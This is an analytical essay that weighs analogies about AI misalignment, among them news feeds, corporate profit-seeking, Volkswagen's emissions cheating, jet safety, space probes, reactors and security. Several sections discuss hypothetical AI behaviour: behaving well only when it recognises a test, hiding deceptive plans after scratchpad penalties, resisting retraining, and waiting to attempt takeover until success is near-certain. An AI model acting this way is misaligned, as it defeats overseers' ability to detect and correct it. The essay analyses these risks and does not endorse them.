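Platforms have made some changes themselves. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use these predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. Engagement still has the most influence on ranking, partly because survey answers are scarce and hard to predict, and partly because companies that depend on advertising hesitate to risk users spending less time on their platforms.

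The feed is a better source of evidence than a thermostat because its ranking is a trained AI system. If its designers wanted to show users what those users value, the feed may be a direct example that misalignment can happen, rather than an analogy. It is weak evidence that misalignment is likely under present training methods, because it concerns one measure on one platform, and that measure did no harm for most tweets. The feed gives some reason for optimism that engineers can correct such a system, but less that companies will have an incentive to do so. None of these studies compared weaker and stronger versions of a ranking system, so they don't show whether the problem grows with capability.

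### Companies that pursue profit

Ajeya Cotra's comparison of AI with the Coca-Cola Corporation doesn't by itself explain why a company would pursue something other than what its people want. In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) propose a mechanism in which companies and machine-learning systems both adapt to increase some quantity, such as profit or reward, within limits that somebody else has set.

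Suppose a factory earns an extra £1,000 for each tonne of waste it releases into a river, and the law allows 100 tonnes a year. If the owners care only about profit, the factory will release exactly 100. If the lawmakers misjudged the river and fish start to die at 90 tonnes, the factory will kill fish every year without breaking the law. Owners who cared about more than profit might have stopped at 60 tonnes, and the mistake in the law would have made no difference.

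LaCroix and Bengio point out that for a simple class of mathematical problems, though not for every problem, the best solution can always be found on the edge of what the constraints allow. They suggest testing whether this is true of a company by asking whether it could earn more if some law were relaxed. They take the effort large corporations put into lobbying as strong evidence that the answer is often yes.

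#### An analogy tested against criteria

Unlike most people who draw analogies with AI, LaCroix and Bengio assess theirs against explicit criteria, which they take from Paul Bartha's work. By these criteria, an analogy is stronger if it has relevant similarities and causal connections, draws a modest conclusion, and is supported by other analogies.

In LaCroix and Bengio's table of similarities, companies and AI systems both adapt in pursuit of a reward, people want the results to benefit society, and this is difficult to bring about. Company bosses can't foresee every situation when writing an employee's contract, and neither can developers when designing a reward. Both tasks are costly, and both groups expect to revise the result. LaCroix and Bengio consider the argument strong.

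But they mostly use AI to draw conclusions about companies. Neural networks that learned from examples became much better at tasks such as translation than earlier programs built from explicit rules. LaCroix and Bengio infer that governments might also do better with broad principles, which need human judgement to apply, than with precise rules that companies can follow to the letter. They mention accounting standards, which in the United States consist largely of rules and in Canada largely of principles. Using companies to learn about AI requires an argument in the opposite direction, and a similarity that matters for one conclusion may be irrelevant to the other.

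The record of contracts, including those between companies and employees, may instead understate how hard it is to align AI. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's reward with an incomplete contract. Suppose a homeowner promises a builder a bonus for finishing a kitchen by June. The contract does not forbid the builder from blocking the neighbour's drive with bricks, because nobody thought of it. Such contracts still work tolerably well because courts and local custom fill many of the gaps. A reward function has no such help unless developers find a way to supply it.

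Chatbots may have narrowed this difference since 2020, because language models have learned many customs, including that builders shouldn't block driveways. But as with the thermostat and the chatbot, a model can have learned what people would want and still not act on it.

LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that they have not listed the differences between companies and AI systems. This is a serious omission, because a single critical difference would defeat the analogy, and at least three differences look important.

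A company is made up of people, and an employee who learns that it is poisoning a river may tell a newspaper or refuse to help. Most employees also know what the law is meant to prevent. An AI system may have no parts that object in this way, which would make companies safer than AI in this respect. But developers can test and retrain an AI system many times before releasing it, whereas a government can't run a company a thousand times under different laws before letting it trade.

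The remaining difference is that a company earning the profit its shareholders want is aligned with them. The factory disappoints the lawmakers and the people who fish in the river, but they did not design it. The comparison works only if lawmakers stand for AI developers and the company stands for the AI system. This is reasonable, since both lawmakers and developers try to steer something they do not fully control. But lawmakers start with a company that already has owners and an aim, while developers start with a network that has neither. The comparison therefore can't show where a misaligned aim would come from.

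#### Power and correction

Of the three cases, only companies are used here to argue that misalignment worsens with capability. LaCroix and Bengio think the mismatch between formal rules and social norms becomes more serious in more powerful entities, such as multinational corporations and advanced AI. An entity that can take more kinds of action needs more rules to approximate a principle such as "do no harm", and each extra rule is another chance for a mistake. The number of rules may grow exponentially.

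This argument about rules is plausible, but it doesn't include a comparison of how large and small companies behave. A large company has more ways around a law than a corner shop, but it also has more inspectors and journalists watching it. If somebody found that companies do more harm per pound of profit as they grow, despite this extra attention, the analogy with AI would become evidence about growing capability.

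Unlike a thermostat, a company can resist correction, for example by lobbying against a law to loosen constraints that cost it money. Any system that can plan and that pursues some quantity might have a similar reason to resist correction. But people do the lobbying, and they already understand politics and have a stake in the outcome, so the example doesn't show whether training would give an AI system such a motive.

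Lawmakers sometimes change what companies pursue. Canadian judges moved away from the view that directors should serve only shareholders, and in 2019 the House of Commons passed a bill that made the change explicit. Directors may now consider employees, consumers, the environment and the company's long-term interests, but they don't have to, so this is a partial correction at best. LaCroix and Bengio observe that laws are often very hard to change in practice.

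Their conclusion offers AI developers some encouragement. If learning from examples captures moral judgement better than written rules do, then training on human judgements should convey what people want better than a list of prohibitions would. The result would still depend on the quality of those judgements. If raters rewarded confident falsehoods, the same training would be very effective at teaching an AI to produce them.

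### Volkswagen and the emissions test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully, and the car met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. In ordinary driving, the software cut the controls back, and the car emitted many times the limit. Volkswagen had been selling cars that passed the test this way for years.

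A laboratory test is a proxy for what a car emits on the road. It is normally a fair one, because the engine runs on the same instructions in both places. Volkswagen is not among Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, but it closely fits their description of a cobra effect, in which an authority rewards a good measurement and somebody improves the result by changing another cause of the measurement that the authority had assumed to be constant. Here that cause was the software's setting. Regulators could ignore it as long as it was the same everywhere, but Volkswagen made it depend on whether the car was being tested.

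Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the car models submitted for an emissions test are clean, 9 per cent are plainly dirty, and 1 per cent contain software that recognises the test. The clean and cheating models pass, and the plainly dirty ones fail. Of every 91 models that pass, 90 are clean and 1 is cheating. The test is useful because it raises the share of clean models from 90 to about 99 per cent. But it also raises the share of cheating models, from 1 to about 1.1 per cent, because it removes only the plainly dirty ones.

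Repeating the same test would not help the inspector tell a clean car from a cheating one, because both are equally likely to pass each time. The inspector has to measure emissions in conditions that the software does not detect as a test. Researchers did this by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and the difference was clear.

Likewise, if an AI system could reliably tell when developers were testing it, and behaved well only then, passing more of those tests would give them no reason to think it less likely to be deceptive. This follows from the arithmetic alone, but the Volkswagen scandal shows that tests can fail this way in practice, even when competent regulators run them, and for a long time.

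The Volkswagen case is no evidence that training would make an AI behave well only in tests, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception on purpose. Running the pollution controls fully all the time had drawbacks, and the engineers knew what a test looked like. No developer writes such an instruction into a chatbot. For training to produce the same behaviour, the system would have to acquire some other aim, learn to recognise tests, and learn to hide the aim during them. Scores might not prevent this, since a system that behaved well only in tests would score as highly as one that always behaved well. But this doesn't show that training does produce such a system, which only experiments on AI systems can settle.

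The Volkswagen case is the most sinister of the three, but it provides the least evidence about AI's aims. The software did exactly what its designers intended, so it isn't an example of misalignment unless one treats the whole company as the misaligned system and regulators as its designers, which raises the same problem as before. The case does support one part of the claim that misalignment is hard to correct. Developers must notice a wrong aim before they can correct it, and a passed test may not show that the aim is right.

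### People noticed, and partly fixed, these failures

Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy can cite the same cases as evidence. Outside researchers found that Twitter's feed was promoting political tweets that people did not want, and experimenters found ways to lessen hostility that seem to reduce engagement only slightly. Canada changed its company law. Road measurements exposed Volkswagen, and its cars could no longer pass emissions tests with the same trick. None of the damage came close to an existential catastrophe, and people never lost the ability to intervene.

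This is evidence against the more pessimistic claims, but it is weaker than it looks. A list of known failures includes only those that somebody noticed, so it will suggest that failures get noticed even if many do not. Nobody knows how many feeds, companies or test results are misleading people now. A fairer estimate would need a list drawn up in advance, like the civil servant's, and a record of how long each failure went unnoticed.

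The known cases are more useful for showing what correction required. It took a second measure that the system was not built to satisfy, such as a survey of users or an exhaust sensor on a moving car, and somebody able and willing to act on it. Volkswagen's regulators had the measure, the power and the will once emissions had been measured on the road. Researchers who study news feeds have such a measure, but only the companies can change the feeds, and they are only partly willing to.

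AI developers own their systems and can retrain them, so they have more power than a regulator has. Getting a second, independent measure is likely to be harder. Developers can ask experts to check a chatbot's answers to a question that ordinary raters got wrong, but only while there are experts who can recognize a right answer. They would also have to avoid training on the new measure so much that it became as unreliable as the old one. The optimist's inference from these cases therefore depends on whether independent checks will keep working on more capable systems, and feeds, companies and cars provide no evidence about that.

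| Source | Mechanism | Critical differences from AI | Claims about AI it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | Engagement stands in for what users value, and the two diverge on political posts | Engineers chose the objective and can read it; the company may have wanted engagement for its own sake | Misalignment can happen; weakly, that it is likely. Reranking trials count against its being hard to correct |
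| Companies | Pursuit of profit leads to the edge of what the law allows, where mistakes in the law do most harm | Companies consist of people and have owners who want the profit; developers can test and retrain AI | Misalignment can happen, if lawmakers stand for developers; weakly, that it is hard to correct. That it worsens with power is argued, not measured |
| Volkswagen | The software recognised the test, so passing did not show how the car behaved on the road | Engineers wrote the deception on purpose | Only that a wrong aim could be hard to notice, which is part of its being hard to correct |

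## Do tools that became safe through use show that AI will too?

News feeds, companies and diesel cars are famous examples because they went wrong. But people have also made many dangerous products safe. Steam boilers used to explode and early aircraft often crashed, and engineers made both far safer by studying what broke. Optimists about AI cite this record to argue that developers can make AI safe in the same way. Pessimists point to machines whose makers had only one chance to get them right.

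### The toaster and the map

The toaster comparison has a serious argument behind it. People have used household appliances for more than a century, and nobody has reported one that developed a goal of its own. A faulty toaster burns the bread or, rarely, starts a kitchen fire, and an electrician can find out why. The Google Maps comparison extends the argument to software that does a mental task better than people but still leaves the decisions to them.

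Both products are predictable because somebody decided what each part should do. In a discussion with Wiblin, Cotra objected to the comparison because developers train AI instead of writing code that specifies what it should do. In Bartha's terms, this is a critical difference because it removes the connection between the designers' intentions and the product's behaviour.

Cotra's objection defeats the argument from design, but it doesn't show that trained systems can't become dependable. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss automatic emergency brakes, which use a neural network to recognise obstacles in front of a car. Nobody wrote the network's rules for recognising a pedestrian. LeCun says that these brakes are now mandatory in Europe and credits them with a 40 per cent fall in frontal collisions. Their task is narrow and their errors are obvious, since the car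 either hits something or stops for no reason. Most tasks that people give a chatbot are broader and harder to check.

Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, agrees that Google Maps is a bad one, but he also thinks it is too easy for pessimists to refute. Karnofsky used it before neural networks dominated the field, and Barnett says well-informed optimists, such as Robin Hanson, don't think about AI this way. Barnett expects AI to improve incrementally while people inspect the systems, choose among them and regulate them more strictly as their effects grow. His optimism depends on what people will do after AI is made, so he can accept everything Cotra says about how developers make it.

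### How jet aircraft became safe

LeCun's comparison of AI with the turbojet is an argument about this kind of correction. In a version quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he expects "iterative refinement" to make AI safe, as it did for cars and aeroplanes. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, but doesn't accept that they will wipe out humanity.

LeCun aims the comparison at people who imagine developers switching on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and immediately losing control of it. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared this with building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and filling it with a thousand passengers without testing it, and said nobody would be so stupid. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes an earlier, half-joking post in which LeCun made a similar point by comparing a runaway AI to a car with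 a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is an example of how this kind of correction works. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made dozens of changes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as flying would, until the metal cracked. They concluded that metal fatigue was the cause, and manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand it.

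Several things made this possible. Nobody could overlook the crashes. The crashes killed everyone on board, but the people who had to solve the problem were alive and still controlled the remaining aircraft. They could reproduce the fault on the ground, and when their first repair missed the cause, they could try again. Airlines and governments also had strong reasons to insist on an answer, because few passengers would board a plane they expected to break up.

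TIME's editors added a note to the interview to say that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. The precedent therefore supports only the claim LeCun makes, that people will be hurt but humanity will survive. It supports even that claim only if AI failures are, like plane crashes, easy to notice and limited in the damage they do.

LeCun told TIME that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet, so he is not predicting that today's chatbots will become safe superintelligences. He said he would build such a system with hard-wired objectives, so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thinks writing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. The turbojet analogy does not support this separate argument. A factory that obeys a badly judged pollution law can still kill fish, and a system that never broke its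 guardrails could likewise do harm if they were badly judged.

### Would there be time to adapt?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a fuller case for correction. They call even electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change society over decades, because inventing a method takes less time than turning it into products and getting organisations to use them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

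Narayanan and Kapoor argue that danger slows adoption further. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any person. Self-driving cars similarly drive, collect data and then drive better, but this has taken more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough to allow a larger one.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer a well-known thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up all the world's resources. Suppose someone sends a robot to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. A robot that took this too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They think that organisations always extend trust in stages like this, so a system without common sense would fail long before anyone let it make important decisions.

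They also expect markets and regulators to reward safety, and cite four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious, and it leads the others in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits, and they left open how it would fare. They believe safety contributed to the difference in success, which is plausible, though four companies are a small sample.

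Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation software, and neither the market nor regulators made them put safety first. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds do. People have also had a century to develop standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car they did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If so, buyers and regulators will correct the failures they can trace but may not correct the others.

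#### Who adopts first

Narayanan and Kapoor studied about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, replies that they looked at the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, in many cases without their hospitals having made any decision about it.

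The AI Futures Project also describes a 2025 failure of Grok, the chatbot built into X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual threats for hours. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This highly visible failure did little to make the company or its users more cautious.

AI developers are the most important early adopters. They are skilled at using AI, few regulations restrict how they use it internally, and they don't have to rebuild a factory first. If a dangerous ability appeared inside one of these companies, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would make little difference.

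In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a criminal attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned system that did harm from inside the laboratory that built it would not have to wait either. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect time to correct failures in ordinary use, but a much weaker reason to expect time to correct harms like these.

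### Machines that get one chance

Critics have attacked the parables in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the book also compares AI with real engineering problems in space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security.

*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the central argument from the book's supplementary material, which divides the future into two periods. In the first, "Before", AI systems are too weak to kill everyone. In the second, "After", a superintelligence could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to align their systems Before, but the alignment must still hold After, in conditions they have never been able to test. If it fails then, nobody will be left to correct it.

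#### Space probes

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which makes the same argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), opens with Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars in 1976. After six years its battery was wearing out, and no technician could reach it. NASA's engineers had prepared for such trouble by designing the probe to accept new software. In November 1982 they sent commands meant to improve how the battery charged, but accidentally overwrote data that the probe used to point its antenna at Earth. NASA never regained contact.

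The Viking mistake was irreversible because it destroyed the engineers' means of correcting mistakes. A training update that made an AI system resist further training might have the same effect. But an AI developer has the system on its own computers and can keep older copies, so it has options that NASA lacked. The comparison therefore depends on whether an AI system could prevent its developer from using those options, as distance kept NASA from reaching Viking.

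Viking 1 was also a success, landing safely on the first attempt and working for years longer than planned. So careful engineers can sometimes get a machine right without a full rehearsal, when they understand the physics and can test most of the parts separately. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained network will pursue, which makes the pessimists' comparison more worrying than the history of space probes alone would suggest. But NASA could lose a probe and build another, so an argument that humanity has only one chance with AI needs a further reason to think that the first failure would be final.

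#### Reactors

In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators keep each generation of neutrons about as large as the last. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, typically of seconds, which gives operators time to adjust the reaction. If the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, it grows too fast for anyone to control. Suppose each generation lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second and is about 0.1 per cent larger than the one before. After one second, the reaction will be 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, times as strong, unless something stops it.

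At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button during a test. The control rods had a design flaw that made them briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered the core, and the reactor exploded. Engineers had seen this effect three years earlier at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. They had a harmless failure to learn from, but nobody corrected the flaw at Chernobyl in time.

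The physics of reactors shows that a process that feeds on itself can speed up faster than the people supervising it can respond. The AI Futures Project expects AI development to become such a process within two to ten years, as AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect only a gradual increase in automation. The comparison with reactors can't settle this disagreement, because nothing in a reactor corresponds to research.

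Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more reassuring conclusion from nuclear power. Accidents mainly harm the country that allows them, so governments have reason to regulate, and countries did not race to build unsafe power stations the way they raced to build weapons. This is consistent with Chernobyl, where people had no time to correct the accident while it was happening but had years afterwards to change other reactors.

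#### Computer security

Computer security also has to deal with attackers. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. Ordinary users may never encounter that input, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. A good record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how the program will perform when somebody is searching for its weaknesses. If a capable AI system were trying to get around its restrictions, it might search for weaknesses in the same way.

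In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat computer security as a success. The internet let worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, do billions of dollars of damage. Society responded by improving browsers and operating systems and paying people to report flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Automatic tools have been better than unaided people at finding some kinds of flaw for years, but defenders have used them too. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was neither smooth nor painless, and that for a short time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

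The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary defences would work against a superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad and everyone else. A good password and some care with emails will protect people from everyone else, but nothing will protect them from Mossad. An organisation that has to worry about foreign spies also tries to ensure its own staff are loyal, which is the counterpart of aligning an AI. The AI Futures Project thinks technical restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time, but will not be enough later.

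### Many small steps

The main objection to the one-chance argument is that developers improve and release AI in many steps. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a prediction from a 2019 conversation with the researcher Rohin Shah that AI systems will fail without causing extinction before they fail in a way that causes it, and that people will presumably learn from the earlier failures instead of patching the system and releasing it again. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is wrong.

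A comment under *The Problem* makes the objection more specific. If AI systems about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the world will be very different when the superhuman systems arrive. The earlier systems could have helped people test the later ones and defend against them.

The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but points out that continuous progress can still be too fast to be safe, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. If a slightly better version of a system appears every week, a fault that takes a year to understand will persist through about fifty versions before anyone can fix it. Whether AI can become safe through use therefore depends on how much it improves in the time people take to find and correct a fault.

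Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that however gradual progress is, some system must be the first that could take control if it tried. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that people were unworried about a takeover by the models of the time because those models weren't capable of one, not because anyone was confident about their motives. Even many examples of good behaviour by such systems are therefore only weak evidence of how the first system capable of a takeover would behave.

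The absence of visible failures may still be some evidence that AI systems are safe. A misaligned system with a one in ten chance of successfully acting against its developers might try anyway, for example because it expected them to replace it soon, and it would probably fail where people could see it. But if systems wait until they are nearly certain to succeed, people will see no failed attempts.

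Narayanan and Kapoor don't think capability alone carries a system over this threshold. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world, and think people can limit the power of very capable systems. They suggest giving each system access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it passes a safety limit. On this view, whether an AI could kill everyone depends on what people have connected it to as well as how capable it is. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable enough system would get the power for itself. This disagreement is a large part of the dispute over small steps, and jets and space probes can't resolve it because none of them has tried to get around a restriction.

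Correcting an AI system may also make its later failures harder to see. Wiblin and Cotra discussed letting a model write its reasoning on a private scratchpad, where it might write that it was going to lie. Wiblin pointed out that if developers penalised the model for this, it might learn to stop writing down its plan, because that could be easier to learn than not lying. Engineers did not face this problem when they strengthened the Comet's successors against fatigue, because metal does not learn from corrections.

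### Visible and survivable

The turbojet and space probe analogies support opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about whether people will be able to notice AI systems' failures and recover from them once those systems are capable enough to do irreversible damage.

A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that developers have to notice and study 20 failures before they can make such systems safe. Each failure has a probability *q* of being irrecoverable. If it is recoverable, people notice it with probability *v*. A recoverable failure that nobody notices teaches them nothing. The chance that they learn all 20 lessons before an irrecoverable failure happens is then:

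[*v*(1 − *q*) / (*v*(1 − *q*) + *q*)]^20

| | People notice 90% of recoverable failures | People notice 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 is irrecoverable | 98% | 82% |
| 1 failure in 20 is irrecoverable | 32% | 0.02% |

For jet engines, *q* is zero when the risk is to humanity's survival, so engineers were always going to get enough chances as long as they noticed some of the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think *q* is close to 1 once systems are capable enough, and that lessons from weaker systems don't count towards the 20. Optimists think most of those lessons do count, and that people will have learned them while *q* was still very small. The numbers in the table are invented, and in reality *q* and *v* would both change as systems improved.

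The evidence on whether AI's faults become visible is mixed. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That information was available in the test data but came too late to be useful on the ward. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, went badly wrong in long conversations that its developers had apparently not anticipated. Both faults were discovered in use after testing had missed them. This favours the optimists where somebody can eventually find out the right answer, as doctors can with sepsis, but it also suggests that people should not rely heavily on pre-release tests.

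Neither system was trying to hide anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and regard it as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect it, and note that defenders can examine a system from the inside. The known cases show that people can catch deception. But like the known failures of feeds and companies, they can't show how often people miss it.

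People have survived every AI failure so far, but that is little evidence that they will survive future ones. Both sides expected people to survive the failures of systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. No invention has wiped out humanity either, but this longer record has a similar limitation, because nobody would be alive to notice if one had.

Results that the two sides predict differently would be more useful evidence. Researchers can check whether a correction that works on one system still works on a more capable system trained in the same way. They can plant faults in increasingly capable systems and see whether inspectors who don't know about the faults keep finding them. They can also compare the time developers take to understand a failure with the time between new versions. If inspectors found steadily fewer of the planted faults, that would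 support the space probe analogy, while steady success would support the turbojet analogy. However, no experiment on weaker systems could completely rule out a change once a takeover became possible.

### Can "AI is different" answer everything?

Pessimists reject comparisons with aircraft, electricity and the internet because they think AI is different. Critics complain that this answer can be used to dismiss any evidence, so no past case could count against the pessimists' view. If someone points out that present systems have not caused a disaster, the pessimist says the worry was about superintelligence. If someone mentions a practical obstacle, such as the time it takes to build data centres, the pessimist says a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it.

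This complaint is fair when a difference is vague, such as "AI will be far more intelligent than a jet engine", but not when it is critical, meaning that it identifies a part of the correction process that would stop working. For example, an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Researchers can investigate that possibility, and someone who relies on such a difference can say in advance what results would change their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is vulnerable to the complaint if they treat every success with weaker systems as irrelevant because it happened in the period they call "Before".

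Optimists can protect their comparisons in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that established patterns will apply to AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful reference class for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, which seems hard to reconcile with using past technologies to predict how AI will spread. They could reply that the speed of adoption depends mostly on the habits of organisations, which AI has not changed much. That reply reasonably defends their forecast about adoption, but it gives no reason to expect a misaligned system's failures to be visible.

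*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" was never supposed to mean predictable, and it relies more on resilience, the capacity to adapt to harm, than on forecasts. For most failures, resilience is useful whichever side is right, but it can't help with a failure that leaves nobody able to respond. The two sides disagree about whether such a failure is likely.

The AI Futures Project compares people who rely on past patterns to the "base-raters" whom the economist Tyler Cowen described in March 2020. The base-raters doubted that the new coronavirus would cause a disaster, because the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The "growthers" extrapolated from how fast the virus was spreading, and they were right. The AI Futures Project concedes that someone could instead choose a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Since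 either side can find an example that supports its view, the pandemic is not much evidence about AI.

The virus example does show what a good reason for departing from past patterns looks like. The growthers could support their claim that this virus was different with case counts, which were rising at a rate anyone could check. Researchers have measured the growth of AI's abilities in many ways, but optimists such as LeCun and Barnett already expect AI to become very capable, so those measurements don't settle the disagreement. A closer counterpart to the case counts would be a measurement of how often AI systems conceal faults from the people checking them, and whether this becomes more common as the systems improve.

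## How do analogies about AI mislead, and what do their defenders reply?

In 2024, Matthew Barnett argued that most analogies about AI risk establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, and that people should largely stop relying on them. He listed several examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had called advanced AI "sort of like" a superior alien species that people invite to be their slaves forever. The journalist Ezra Klein had written of coders casting spells without knowing what will come through the portal. Rob Wiblin had imagined trying to work out how octopuses think before they exist, with only their ancestor, the sea snail, to study.

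Barnett accepts that comparisons like these can help explain an idea, but he objects to using them as arguments. Many readers wrote replies defending them.

### Pictures and models

A model of a system describes its parts and how they interact, so that someone can predict what the system will do. Barnett's main complaint is that an analogy can make listeners feel they have such a model when they have only a picture. This can happen even if the speaker doesn't claim to offer a model. Russell hedged his comparison, but a reader may still imagine hostile visitors.

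Some readers replied that Barnett relies on comparisons himself. He had described the future he expects, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", fill roles shaped for humans and befriend hundreds of millions of people. One reader said this sounds like raising children, which makes the prospect of AIs everywhere seem reassuring, and that the same prospect would seem alarming after a paragraph about incomprehensible minds trained on the internet. The reader thought a hidden comparison was worse than an open one, because listeners can see what an open comparison assumes and dispute it. Barnett answered that he meant the passage to be evocative, not to be an argument, and added a note to make this clearer.

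Barnett had also called his picture a simple extension of existing trends. Another reader objected that extending a trend is also reasoning by analogy, since it assumes that future AI will resemble recent AI in whatever produced the trend. This is true, but today's AI systems are a better source for comparison than aliens, because they are real, researchers can examine them, and developers may train later systems in much the same way. Anyone who extends the trend still has to show that greater capability won't change the result.

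One of Barnett's critics drew the opposite conclusion from this point, arguing that the alien comparison is safer because we don't know what aliens are like. The critic said that friendly aliens are as easy to imagine as hostile or indifferent ones, so the comparison makes our ignorance clear, whereas comparing AI with today's chatbots encourages people to assume that present methods will keep working. Barnett replied that the word "alien" brings to mind a fairly definite caricature, a being with no shared history and none of our concepts, which in Hollywood films is often bent on extermination. They disagreed about what listeners imagine, which an experiment could investigate, and Barnett admitted that he could report only what came to his own mind.

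### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever?

In her conversation with Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be cute, and its owner may try hard to guide it, but as an adult it could still tear the owner's face off. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is possible, but to show that it is plausible, she would need a reason, not just an unpleasant image, to think that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a retriever. An advocate can always find an animal that suits the argument, so the choice of animal is very weak evidence.

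One reader answered that the retriever is the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that people do not breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers select AI systems for it during training. He thought people could defend either animal in this way, and that neither should serve as a model for AI.

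This exchange was more useful than either comparison because it identified a feature that matters, whether something has selected for good behaviour. People have also argued about that feature elsewhere by comparing AI training to animal breeding. One pessimist pointed out that breeders start with an animal whose traits they know and can change it only a little in each generation, while AI developers have no familiar starting point. A critic replied that developers have far more control than breeders, since they can specify billions of examples of how a network should respond, and nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The first difference suggests that alignment is harder than breeding and the second suggests that it is easier, so weighing them requires studying how AI is trained.

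Cotra's comparison also has a more modest defence. Many people assume that an AI will turn out well if its developers treat it as good parents treat a child. The chimpanzee weakens that assumption because it is a real case in which a kind upbringing is not enough, just as dumb holes might weaken one objection to Hawking's prediction. Barnett agrees that appearances can deceive but sees no strong reason to think they do with AI.

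### Stricter with the other side

Pessimists easily find the flaws in the comparisons with toasters and Google Maps, but Barnett complains that they examine their own analogies less strictly. He says that on forums where people worry about AI, he meets more resistance when he compares future AI with domesticated animals than he thinks he would if he compared it with aliens, even though nobody has ever observed aliens. He concedes that he is relying on his own unreliable memory.

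One reader replied that someone can reject a bad analogy without rejecting analogy in general. Cotra rejected the comparison with Google Maps because nobody designs an AI's behaviour in that way. She would have applied a double standard if she had dismissed it on the grounds that analogies prove nothing and then offered the chimpanzee analogy as proof. The reader doubted that pessimists do this.

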